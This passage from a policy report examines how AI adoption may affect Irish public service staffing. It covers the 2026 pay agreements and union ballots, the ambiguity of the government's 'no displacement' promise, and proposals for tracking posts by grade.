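### What has happened to staffing so far

The British and Australian trials were too short to show whether departments later employed fewer people.

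Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, told a conference that hiring patterns had changed in the sectors that had adopted AI most effectively, according to The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026). The conference also heard that AI had affected young and older workers about equally. It is risky to apply this evidence from the wider economy to the public service, which does not close offices when it loses customers, but it suggests that looking only for dismissals would miss the early effects of AI.

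Britain's civil service may eventually offer a closer comparison. In March 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said the government would cut its running costs by 15 per cent by the end of the decade, that about 10,000 jobs could go, and that technology would help. But even if staff numbers fall, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed, because ministers chose the cut before they knew what the tools could do. Departments might cut posts first and leave the remaining staff to find out whether AI can cover the work.

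A rise in staff numbers would be just as ambiguous, because AI could remove thousands of clerical posts while the state hired a larger number of nurses and teachers. The Irish public service has already grown a great deal since the financial crisis, as the population has grown and aged.

### What the pay agreements provide

The most recent completed pay agreement expired at the end of June 2026, according to Ibec's *Current public sector agreement ends on 30 June* (2026). It gave general pay increases of 9.25 per cent over two and a half years, plus 1 per cent for local bargaining.

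Employers and unions had accepted that the public service should take "a lead role" in adapting to new technology, including by "maximising the benefits" of AI, automation and data analytics. The Government of Ireland's *Better Public Services & Public Sector Pay Agreement* adds that they would work together to carry out these changes. An April 2024 parliamentary answer recorded by the Oireachtas described this cooperation as "dialogue and engagement".

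Those terms gave unions reason to expect discussion, but not a veto. The unions also made a commitment by signing, and would have found it hard to oppose AI in principle afterwards. If the health service wrote its AI strategy while the agreement was in force, Callinan's complaint about the health service suggests that the discussion did not always happen.

The replacement, a draft deal from November 2026, would raise pay by 10.75 per cent over 33 months and includes "commitments on reform and artificial intelligence" (McNally, *Public sector pay deal*, 2026). The government and unions would review it if the economy got worse (The Irish Times, *Public pay deal will be reviewed if economy deteriorates*, 2026). If it follows directly from the old agreement, it would run until the end of March 2029.

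Fórsa's *Public Sector Deal* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that 77.8 per cent of the union's voting members accepted the pay deal, on a turnout of 87 per cent. Other unions, including Siptu, had yet to vote, according to The Irish Times' *Country’s largest public sector union votes to accept national pay deal* (2026). The overall result is expected on 18 December, according to an RTÉ report quoted in WorldbyStorm's blog post *Forsa ballot on the Public Sector Pay deal expected this lunchtime* (2026). Fórsa's members voted on the whole package, so their vote does not show that they are happy with its terms on AI.

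The pay rise creates some pressure to cut posts. A 10.75 per cent increase would raise the invented team's pay bill from €600,000 to €664,500. With nine officials instead of ten, the bill would be about €598,000. Cutting one post would therefore pay for everyone else's rise, and a department with a tight budget would notice that. The saved hours would then be needed to cover the missing official's work, so they could not also shorten the queue.

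Much depends on how specific the new commitments on AI are in practice. A duty to consult does little for staff if their department has already signed a contract with a supplier. They would benefit more from a right to see the plan before the purchase and from retraining during working hours. Other countries are negotiating over AI too. Trovati's *Agreement on the public sector pay deal* reports that an Italian agreement for 205,000 state employees includes new rules on the use of AI.

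Martin's forum could help with questions that involve more than one employer, such as how to retrain clerical staff for jobs in a different public body. It would be more useful and have more influence if departments had to show it their staffing plans for each major redesign, with unions present, than if it met only to exchange views.

### What would break the promise

"Displacement" could mean anything from dismissing an official to giving them different work. The word matters because a department could do several unpopular things without clearly contradicting what Martin or Chambers said. This is one reasonable reading:

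| What a department does because of AI | Martin: no displacement | Chambers: no intention to cut numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses staff | Broken | Broken, if this is government policy |
| Moves staff to comparable jobs, with training | Kept | Kept |
| Moves staff to worse or distant jobs against their will | Broken | Kept |
| Leaves vacancies unfilled to shrink the workforce | Open to argument | Broken |
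| Hires more slowly, but numbers still grow | Kept | Kept |

Unfilled vacancies are likely to cause the most argument. If someone retires and the post is left empty, ministers could say that nobody was displaced. Unions could reply that the post was displaced, and that the remaining staff must deal with the software's mistakes. Both would have a point, so it would be better to agree on what "displaced" means before the first dispute.

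Outsourcing is another way to get around the promise. If a supplier's employees, rather than officials, check the AI's output, the number of public servants falls but people still do the work, possibly for lower pay. Outsourcing was already a concern during the previous pay talks, and Fórsa's *2024-2026 Public Sector Pay Agreement FAQs* (2024) included a separate question about it.

Total headcount will not show whether the government has kept its word, because hiring nurses can offset the loss of clerks. A better check would be for the department to publish the number of posts by grade in each office that introduces a major AI system, both before the change and two years later. It could also explain any fall and report where the staff went. Some falls would have causes other than AI, such as fewer applications. But without these figures, managers would have little reason to record that they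 left a post empty because of AI.

Ministers could also make a narrower promise that they are more likely to keep. They could rule out compulsory redundancies because of AI, promise retraining for anyone whose work disappears, and admit that some posts will go as people retire. This would be less comforting than "no displacement", but officials can work out for themselves how a redesign would affect jobs, and they may be more willing to help with it if ministers have been honest about the result.
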